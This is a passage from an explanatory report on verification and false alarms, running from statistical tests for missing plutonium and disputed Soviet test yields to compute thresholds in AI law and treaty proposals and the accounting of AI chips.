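The running total and the CUSUM on original data are best at detecting the steady loss, as the theorem predicts. But they detect a loss of 50 kg only 9 per cent of the time, which is the best guarantee available at this plant, and 50 kg is enough plutonium for six bombs by the IAEA's figure. The loss would have to reach about 508 kg for the guaranteed probability of detection to be 95 per cent. If the operator recalibrated the instruments after every balance, the standard deviation of the total would fall to 20.8 kg, and the guaranteed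 probability of detecting 50 kg would rise to 78 per cent.

The report recommends using two tests together, one on the sum of the original discrepancies and one on the adjusted data. It advises against running all the tests at once, because that would produce too many false alarms. A later Karlsruhe paper, *The GEMUF Test and Issues to the Near-Real-Time-Accountancy*, describes a method that aims to estimate the violator's pattern from the data and then approximate the best test against it. The theorem still limits how well any such method can perform against the violator's best pattern.

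### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The inspector can run the test without knowing *M*, since the threshold depends only on the errors, but the guarantee depends on *M*. Avenhaus and Zamir assume a critical mass, so that a smaller amount is worthless to the violator and a larger one adds nothing. This roughly fits a state that wants exactly one bomb and has one plant. A more patient state could take 3 units this year and 3 the next. Each year's test would have a 22 per cent chance of detecting the diversion, for a combined probability of 39 per cent, compared with 53 per cent if the state took all 6 units in one year. Taking 3 units from each of two similar plants would have the same effect.

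A longer window would include both halves in one total. This helps against a violator who keeps taking 0.5 units a period, but a violator with a fixed target can slow down while the errors keep accumulating. For a total of 6 units, the guaranteed probability of detection falls from 53 per cent over 12 periods to 34 per cent over 24 and 19 per cent over 60.

The theorem also applies only to monitoring with a fixed end date. *Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences* (Avenhaus, 1984) determines the best procedure for a fixed window but offers only a general framework for monitoring that never ends. The CUSUM can run indefinitely, but it is the fastest test only when the inspector knows the rate of loss. A fixed window is also administratively convenient because governments expect the inspector to confirm at regular intervals that nothing is missing.

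The inspector also needs to know σ. If the inspector in the 12-period example overestimates it by 30 per cent, the threshold is too high and the detection probability falls from 53 to 34 per cent. If the true value is 30 per cent larger than the estimate, the false-alarm probability doubles to about 10 per cent. The inspected party has an interest in an overestimate, and often supplies the data used to estimate σ. Avenhaus and colleagues point out that anyone can calculate the running total without knowing how the errors are related, whereas the adjusted tests need the full error structure. However, the simulations of a four-month loss showed that the running total is not always the safer choice.

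The most doubtful assumption is that the operator reports its data truthfully. If a state removes 6 units and also overstates its closing stock by 6 units, its MUF looks normal, and the running total will raise an alarm no more often than at a plant with an honest operator. Inspectors guard against this by measuring a sample of the items and comparing their results with the operator's figures. Under suitable assumptions, the best test for a single period subtracts the total of those differences, *D*, from the MUF.

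A falsifier has to keep the records consistent over several periods, since an inflated closing stock becomes the next period's opening stock. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* took this into account and found that MUF − *D* was no longer the best test, and that a combination weighting MUF and *D* according to their variances did better. The inspector therefore needs independent measurements throughout the window and cannot rely on the operator's books to show how much is missing.

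## False alarms and their costs

An annual test with a 5 per cent false-alarm probability goes off at an honest plant about once in twenty years, but an inspectorate watches many plants. Suppose it tests 200 sets of accounts every year, and 199 come from parties that are honest or nearly so. Those 199 produce about ten false alarms a year. The one violator has a 50 per cent chance of causing an alarm, which adds half a true alarm a year on average, so only about one alarm in twenty is true.

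In general, if a share *p* of the parties are violators, *D* is the detection probability and *α* is the false-alarm probability,

share of alarms that are true = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*α*)

The inspector can increase this share by raising the threshold, but will then miss more violations. The table uses the same 200 parties and the same violation, and assumes normally distributed errors.

| False-alarm probability | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting the violator | Share of alarms that are true |
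|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 64% | 3% |
| 5% | 10 | 50% | 5% |
| 1% | 2 | 25% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 7% | 27% |

Even in the last row most alarms are false, and by then the violator almost always escapes.

Waiting for a second alarm helps more. If errors in different years are independent, an honest party has a 0.25 per cent chance of causing alarms two years running and a violator has a 25 per cent chance, so about one in three such pairs of alarms indicates a real violation. But waiting gives the violator another year, and the method fails if a systematic error persists from one year to the next. Checking by some other means, such as opening the equipment and weighing what is inside, is more reliable but slower and more expensive.

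The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows. If ten of the 200 parties were cheating instead of one, about a third of the alarms would be true. Two governments that disagree about how likely a rival is to cheat can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm, even if both calculate correctly.

### Missing plutonium in Japan and Europe

Plutonium plants provide the best record of real alarms. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reviewed cases in Japan, France and Britain. Edwin Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, and chose the cases to show that accounting had failed, so they are weak evidence of how often it works.

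The review starts from a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Japan's planned reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which would handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. With a measurement error of 1 per cent and one stocktaking a year, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

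That figure implies a standard deviation of about 75 kg and an alarm threshold of about 123 kg. So roughly once in twenty years, a plant that had diverted nothing would seem to be missing enough plutonium for 15 bombs. A state that took 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 to 6 per cent. If the inspector lowered the threshold to 8 kg, a plant with no diversion would exceed it in almost half of all years.

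The estimate is still untested at Rokkasho, where the reprocessing plant remained unfinished in September 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). Construction began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rokkasho redux* (2024), and the operator ran trials with radioactive material from 2006 to 2008. By May 2026 it had moved the completion date 27 times. The current deadline is the end of March 2027, but the local governor expects another delay, as Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reported.

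The operator plans to separate the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028 and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). At 3.2 tonnes a year, with the same 1 per cent error and yearly stocktaking, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be about 105 kg, or 13 significant quantities.

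The alarms at Tokai, an older Japanese nuclear site, were real. One plant there made reactor fuel from plutonium powder. From the time the plant opened in 1988, powder stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks and corners. The operator, PNC, and experts from Los Alamos designed an instrument to measure the stuck powder in place, but its error was about 15 per cent. By 1994 the discrepancy in the plant's plutonium accounts had grown to 69 kg. Even if all of it was in the equipment, the measurement could be off by about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

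The agency wanted PNC to cut open the sealed cabinets where staff handled the powder, and PNC resisted. The dispute continued until an American campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made it public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing the old cabinets, and announced in November 1996 that the discrepancy was below 10 kg, which could still have been more than a significant quantity.

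By January 2003, staff at the Tokai reprocessing plant had measured a total of 206 kg less plutonium than should have arrived in used fuel. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg of this to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the amount of plutonium in waste so precisely.

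The alarm at Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England, came from a real loss, though not a theft. In mid-2004 a pipe began to leak at one of the two tanks where staff measured the incoming plutonium. About 190 kg of plutonium escaped over some nine months. If the leak was steady, it passed one significant quantity within two weeks. The plant's safeguards department noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and staff took another month to confirm the cause. The department still noticed the problem before the safety staff, who had several faulty instruments.

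Thorp is the closest this record comes to a trial of the tests for slow losses, and the result was poor. In 2001 the operator and officials of Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, described frequent accounting at the plant as "fully operational". After the leak, the operator's review said that the system was not meant to follow material that closely. Euratom had its own access to the plant's data and ran its own statistical tests, but Lyman found no sign that its inspectors had noticed anything.

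| Plant | Discrepancy | Outcome by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokai fuel plant | 69 kg | Mostly false: most of the plutonium was in the equipment |
| Tokai reprocessing plant | 206 kg | Unresolved: 59 kg still unexplained |
| Cadarache, France | "Unacceptable", in Euratom's words | Probably false: after two years Euratom accepted that measurement differences and poor old records explained it |
| Sellafield, yearly audit | 29.6 kg | Unresolved: the operator denied that any material had left |
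| Thorp | 190 kg | True: a leak |

Lyman reports no case in which a discrepancy turned out to be diversion, which fits the base-rate arithmetic. But the unexplained amounts at Tokai's reprocessing plant and Sellafield total about 89 kg. Measurements that inaccurate could not have ruled out a theft of 8 kg.

### The disputed Soviet tests

Unlike those discrepancies, the systematic error in the American seismic formula led the United States to accuse the Soviet Union of cheating. The resulting dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty lasted from the first reports in 1976 until 1990. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits seismic waves much more strongly than the hot rock beneath Nevada, as the Office of Technology Assessment explained to Congress in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988).

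The US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit as soon as the two countries started observing it in April 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. A partial correction in 1977 left the yield estimates too high, and the Reagan administration later made the accusation publicly.

Meanwhile, seismologists checked the yields another way, using waves that travel along the ground. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* used these waves from the larger Soviet tests of 1976 to 1982 to recalibrate the formula for waves that travel through the hot or cold rock below, and it confirmed a large bias. In January 1987, Sykes wrote in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, a *Scientific American* article, that analysts had generally overestimated the Soviet yields.

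By 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment had found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number came out above the limit. Random error alone would produce this pattern, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons should measure too high. The office concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with compliance.

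This study is not fully independent of the other critics, because Gregory van der Vink directed it and the seismologist Lynn Sykes sat on its advisory panel. But the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had little reason to favour Moscow, told the Senate in 1987 that it had reached a similar conclusion.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* set out the sceptics' argument that the treaty was basically unverifiable because the method was accurate only to a factor of two. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. That was possible, but van der Vink and Paine put the chance of a 300-kiloton test measuring 150 or less at under one in 40. In June 1988 the head of the American arms control agency still told Congress that violations were likely, on the grounds that the United States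 could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, though being unable to verify compliance is not evidence of a violation.

Two months later, an American test also appeared to exceed the limit. The Americans had invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to watch their preferred method, which measures the shock wave with a cable buried beside the bomb. The method gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department said the explosion was within the limit, and the Soviet news agency, which had seismic readings of 140 kilotons, agreed. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The Senate approved the treaty that September.

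The false alarm also helped to delay its own correction. The treaty's protocol required each side to hand over the true yields of two explosions at each distinct test area, which would have corrected the formula. But the exchange was to take place on ratification, which senators held up partly because they doubted the measurements. The two governments finally exchanged the data in 1988, 12 years late. Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, thought that officials opposed to further limits had found the doubts useful. If so, those officials might have remained opposed even if earlier data had settled the doubts.

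Small explosions still cause alarms that nobody can settle. The Los Angeles Times' *Data From Russian Tests Unclear to CIA* reports that in 1999 the CIA could not identify the nature of two Russian tests in the Arctic, which Russia described as conventional explosions. In 2020 the State Department judged that Russia had carried out experiments with some nuclear yield, but it did not know how many, if any, had taken place in 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) reported that the Biden administration later reached the same conclusion. Because the United States holds itself to zero yield, the dispute is about whether a nuclear explosion happened at all, and correcting the size estimates would not resolve it.

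### What a check gives away

An on-site inspection can settle many alarms, but the inspected state may have good reasons to refuse one. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides were arguing about how many alarms each could check on the other's territory, and how many chances to spy those visits would provide. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

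A rough calculation shows that removing false alarms would have done more than the four inspections in dispute to help inspectors find a secret test. Suppose that 50 suspicious events occur in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose events at random. Seven visits give a 14 per cent chance of picking the test, and three give 6 per cent. If better instruments cut the number of suspicious events to ten, three visits give a 30 per cent chance.

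The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of conflict is the main reason states rarely limit their weapons. Inspections have to show enough to deter cheating, yet they also show where a state is weak. In their model, a state under a limit can secretly try to arm in each period. Leaving out the discount on future gains, it does better to comply if

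(*λ* + (1 − *λ*)*τ*) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

*λ* is the chance that arming succeeds in that period, *k* is the cost of arming, and *G* is how much better off success would leave the state than punishment. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, and *τ* is the chance of detecting an attempt before it succeeds. With *λ* = 0.1, *G* = 20, *k* = 0.5 and *S* = 4, the inspector needs a *τ* of about 31 per cent.

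There is also an upper limit on *τ*. More access raises the chance of detection, but it also improves the inspecting side's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, that side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. If that point is below 31 per cent, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model, but note that these would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied. If any alarm ends the agreement, the bracket in the formula falls by the false-alarm probability. If that probability is 5 per cent per period, the inspector must detect 36 per cent of attempts instead of 31. False alarms would then rule out an otherwise possible agreement that was safe only up to a detection rate of 33 per cent.

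Iraq before the 2003 war is a striking example of a false alarm. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at sites belonging to the office that ran Saddam's personal security, which was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. American intelligence had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, and Washington was trying to organise a coup, so Saddam's enemies would have learned from a thorough search how to reach him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

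The false alarm over Iraq was harder to clear because earlier violations had been missed. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear work before 1991 and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, so American analysts expected to find little evidence and did not count its absence in Iraq's favour. Coe and Vaynman believe that an agreement would have prevented the war if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam. That is hard to test because the American government also wanted to remove him from power.

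Negotiators can sometimes design a check that reveals less. In the talks that led to the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and place, then decided it could not accept the same access to its own sites. It later devised a sensor for a single missile factory that could show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Both governments accepted that the sensor might miss some violations.

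Daley applies the problem to AI by imagining an agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. To check an alarm at a data centre, an inspector might need to know how many chips it holds, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are calculating. Those facts would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory trains its models. Even summary reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The inspected country also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from records the inspector keeps today.

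Daley therefore expects better analysis software to expose more secrets as well as more violations. A country that fears losing secrets will hand over less data, which leaves more alarms unresolved and gives domestic opponents a reason to demand even stricter checks.

A Lawfare article describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without showing the data. An American inspector could in principle confirm that a Chinese training run was within the limit and learn nothing else. Daley accepts that such methods can limit what a single exchange reveals, but considers it unproven that they would work across a whole inspection system against a hostile state, which can combine the answers with satellite images, power use and hiring records. Neither article reports a trial at a working data centre, so the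 disagreement is about what engineers might achieve.

### More alarms or fewer

Lyman wanted inspectors to accept more false alarms. Advisers proposed the 5 per cent limit on false alarms in the 1970s, and Lyman argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed what people would put up with. Passengers now accept airport searches that nearly always find nothing. A terrorist group might need only one or two bombs, and there may be no chance to stop it once it has the plutonium.

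The cost of the clean-out at Tokai supports this view. If each alarm costs $100 million to resolve and one in twenty is true, inspectors spend $2 billion for every real loss they find, which is much less than a nuclear explosion in a city would cost.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. On this view, officials already dismiss too many alarms. The Soviet test dispute is a counterexample, since Washington pressed a charge for years on poor evidence.

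The first argument for fewer alarms is that they take up inspectors' time. Cochran notes that limited resources and resistance from member states already keep the IAEA's inspections less frequent than its goals require. The comparison with airports is also weaker than it looks, because a second search at an airport takes a few minutes and causes only brief embarrassment. The alarms at Tokai and Cadarache took two years or more to resolve, and a search of a missile factory or an AI laboratory might permanently expose its secrets.

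A lower threshold also gains very little where measurements are poor. Under Miller's assumptions for Rokkasho, raising the false-alarm probability from 5 to 20 per cent would raise the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss from 6 to 23 per cent, but nearly all of that increase comes from alarms that would occur even if nothing were missing. The same change helps much more with a 100 kg loss, raising the chance of detection from 38 to 69 per cent.

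The harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. Lyman's argument is convincing when the next step is to recalibrate an instrument or remeasure a tank, which an operator can do quickly and without accusing anyone, but much less so when it is a public charge or a demand to enter secret sites. At Thorp, a more sensitive test followed by a quick look at the pipes might have saved months. At the Tokai fuel plant, a lower threshold would have changed nothing, because the operator and the IAEA both knew about the 69 kg and disagreed about whether to open the cabinets.

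## Compute thresholds and what they count

The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium dates from the 1970s, and a kilogram of plutonium is as useful to a bomb-maker now as it was then. Laws and proposed treaties on advanced AI also use a quantity, the compute used to train a model, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount. Training compute is also harder to define than a quantity of plutonium, because developers usually build a model in stages. They start with a very large run, called pre-training, and then adjust the parameters in smaller runs that use specialised examples (fine-tuning) or reward successful answers (reinforcement learning). Other companies may then adjust the model again. Whether a series of small additions ever crosses a threshold depends on which of these stages count toward the total under the law.

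### Thresholds in law

In December 2026, compute thresholds are in force in the European Union and California. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Training compute | In force | Effect of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP | August 2025 | The model normally counts as "general-purpose", and its provider must document it |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | August 2025 | The EU presumes a "systemic risk", and the provider must test the model, secure it and report serious incidents |
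| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | January 2026 | The developer must publish a report on each new model, and a large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | January 2027 | Similar duties, but with 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's 15 days |

The European figures come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission intends to enforce the act but do not bind companies. The lower figure applies to models that generate language, images or video. The American figures are in the acts themselves, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced models, according to the American Enterprise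 Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A developer may train a model of any size if it accepts the duties that apply above these thresholds. A company that stays just below a threshold breaks no rule. Accumulation is also lawful when a model grows past the threshold through additions that aren't counted.

### Adding up the stages in Europe

Under the European rule, a single developer's compute on a model counts toward a running total. The total starts with the large pre-training run and includes everything the developer later does to the model, even after it goes on sale. The developer must estimate the total before pre-training begins. If the estimate is below 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must keep tracking the total for as long as the model exists, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. A company that pre-trains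 with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then adds three rounds of 10²⁴ FLOP each would cross it in the third round. A new pre-training run, however, starts a new count.

The total also includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer throws away, and the compute used to train any existing parameters the developer merges into the model. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

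The developer supplies the figure, and the Commission's standard of accuracy allows it to be wrong by up to 30 per cent. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. It can estimate the total from the size of the model and its data, or from the number, speed and running time of its chips. Comparing the two results would expose some mistakes, but both calculations rely on the company's own records.

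The guidelines set a different rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. They normally become responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If they can't find out or estimate the original's compute, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

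The Commission does not explain how to treat a series of modifications. Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and five companies each add 9 × 10²⁴ in turn. Together they add one and a half times the original compute, but each addition is less than a third of it. If each company may measure the one-third threshold against the latest version's total compute, the permitted addition grows with each step. After *n* additions of almost a third, the total is nearly (4/3)ⁿ times the original, or close to ten times after eight additions.

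There is a similar gap just below the main threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. The second company added only 22 per cent, and the first did not make the change, so it seems neither would have to notify the Commission.

The Commission has ways to close both gaps. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its compute. But someone has to notice the model first, and a chain of small modifications triggers no notification. When it wrote the rule, the Commission expected few modifications to reach one-third, and it reserved the right to change its approach.

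### Adding up the stages in California and New York

California counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes. New York's definition is almost identical, and the EU also adds up one developer's successive modifications.

It is less clear whether the acts cover a company that modifies somebody else's model. Both apply to a "frontier developer", which must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the definition. If the original run counts towards that amount, anyone who fine-tunes a model already above the threshold is covered. The more natural reading is that the company has to use the 10²⁶ FLOP itself. In that case, three companies could take turns training a shared model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, and none of them would be a frontier developer even though the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP total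 would make it a frontier model.

New York's act covers part of this gap because it defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. The state could treat three companies that coordinated their work as one developer. The clause would not help if each company independently improved a published model. California's definitions have no equivalent. They combine the revenue of affiliated companies when deciding whether a developer is large, but do not combine their compute.

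New York's legislature first passed a broader definition. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original bill covered models distilled from a frontier model, as well as other models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill placed broad duties on large models without being specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments removed the cost test and the distillation clause. A company can now train a small model on the outputs of a very large one without the small model counting as a frontier model.

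### Ceilings in proposed treaties

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that four specify compute limits. The four, all from 2025, are a draft agreement against superintelligence by Scher and colleagues, a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Some also limit processing speed, measured in operations per second.

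| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Speed prohibited above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ a second | 10¹⁷ a second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ a second | 10¹⁸ a second |

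The highest proposed compute ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. The ceilings range from a tenth of the EU's threshold for stricter duties to ten times California's threshold.

A limit on computing speed controls how quickly a project's total can build up. At 10¹⁹ operations a second, a project would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and at 10²⁰ it would need about four months. Sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. An inspector can estimate a site's top speed by counting its chips, without knowing what they have been calculating.

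### Divided work and later improvements

A developer can divide one training run among several data centres. The legal total stays the same, because an operation counts wherever it takes place, but an inspector who judges each site separately could miss a violation. If five sites each contribute 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each is well below a limit of 10²⁶, but their sum exceeds it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to become a serious problem, since better methods of distributed training could allow groups of perhaps 5,000 chips to work together on one large run. They add that a state breaking an agreement would have more reason to spread its work than a company free to use one large site.

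One proposal resembles the material balance at a plutonium plant. Each data centre would keep a register of what its chips have done, inspectors would check the entries, and the operator would show that too little unexplained chip time remains for a prohibited run. The balance has to be very accurate. Ten thousand chips at the speed assumed above perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. If inspectors cannot account for 1 per cent of that, the gap is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than the lowest of the proposed ceilings. As with plutonium, inspectors would need to add up the gaps across sites and years.

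A model can also improve after its main training run. The European, Californian and New York totals include the developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the compute used to run the finished model. A model that works longer on each problem, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can do better without more training. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training but accept that future agreements may have to cover later training and use.

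Two of the treaty proposals have separate rules for later training. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, whatever compute they use. A compute limit on post-training also needs a rule for successive rounds, because eleven rounds of 9 × 10²² FLOP, each under the limit, add up to almost 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow. A rule based on capability avoids this problem but requires someone to measure the capability.

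### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

Better algorithms are harder to deal with, because they need no additional compute at all. Suppose that a certain ability takes *C* FLOP today and that efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the same ability takes

*C* / *g*ᵗ

If efficiency triples every year, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. A company that trains a new model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP every year would never cross California's threshold, but after three years its latest model would match one that would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start.

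The factor of three is an assumption. Koopmanschap and Barten expect algorithmic progress to force compute limits down over time but do not estimate how fast, so the table shows a range of rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute that matches 10²⁶ FLOP after two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP matches 10²⁶ | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP matches 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
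| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5 times | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 1 year | 2 years |

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit it above 10²⁷. The last column shows how long these thresholds would remain effective if nobody revised them. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after about four years a developer could match the ability that initially required 10²⁷ FLOP without needing a licence.

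A single rate is also a simplification. A new method may help with mathematics and do little for biology, or work well only in very large runs, so the compute needed for one dangerous ability might fall much faster than average.

More careful accounting would not solve this. The European rules exclude research that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method. This exclusion is sensible for measuring one model, since nobody could divide the compute used to develop an idea among all the models that later use it. But it also leaves the work that weakens the threshold most out of the total.

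### A first filter or the wrong quantity

The main argument for compute is practical. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable measure at present, because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can easily estimate. Developers also know this number early because they have to reserve chips before a large run begins, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not yet exist. California's act requires the officials who review its definition to consider the same practical points: whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

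Critics reply that compute is only a stand-in for what legislators care about. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* finds that compute is the most common legal test for a frontier model, but argues that the important task is to capture the most worrying capabilities without holding back development. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained only to play chess or predict the weather, using 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well above the EU's lower threshold but is not a general-purpose model. They also allow for a broadly capable model that falls below the threshold.

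California's legislature chose a compute threshold despite advice to consider other factors too. According to the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, the expert group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) thought that a definition based purely on training compute was not the best approach, partly because training needs change all the time. Legislators then narrowed the bill further to meet objections. A California Assembly analysis says their changes included excluding every model below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation.

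Compute works better as a first filter in Europe than in California because the European Commission can correct mistakes in both directions. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing such a risk. California's act has no similar procedure for individual models. State officials can recommend a new definition each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt it. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments for the first review until June 2026.

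Some officials in California already want to go beyond the 2025 act. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to meet. The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That cap would limit an activity and could cover a series of small training runs.

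How a threshold should be revised also depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to single out leading developers has to rise if they use more compute every year. California's reviewers have to keep the definition at the frontier of AI development, and the Commission expects its standard for "high-impact capabilities" to rise as the best models improve. But a treaty meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach needs a threshold that falls, because older abilities remain dangerous after leading developers have moved past them. California's legislature acknowledged this when it wrote that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

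The parties to a treaty could agree on a schedule of reductions in advance, but they would have to guess how fast efficiency will improve. Suppose they cut the ceiling to a third of its previous level every year. If efficiency improves fivefold a year, after four years the ceiling would permit models that would originally have required 7.7 times the limit. If efficiency only doubles each year, the ceiling would be about five times stricter than intended. The schedule would also soon reach ordinary research. A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to about 1.2 × 10²³ in four years, close to the level at which the EU begins to regard a model as general-purpose, and inspectors would have to monitor much smaller sites, which are harder to find.

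## Telling hidden compute from normal growth

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training compute only on the chips they know about. They could try to account for chips the way a nuclear plant accounts for plutonium, by adding up what factories have made, subtracting what they find at declared sites, and investigating the difference. Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium, some of which sticks to the inside of pipes. But nobody kept such accounts from the start, and sales are growing so fast that a large diversion can be smaller than the error in sales forecasts.

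### A material balance for chips

Koopmanschap and Barten assembled a rough balance from estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

| | Chips | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI chips worldwide | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, with no company named | 1.1 million | 6% |
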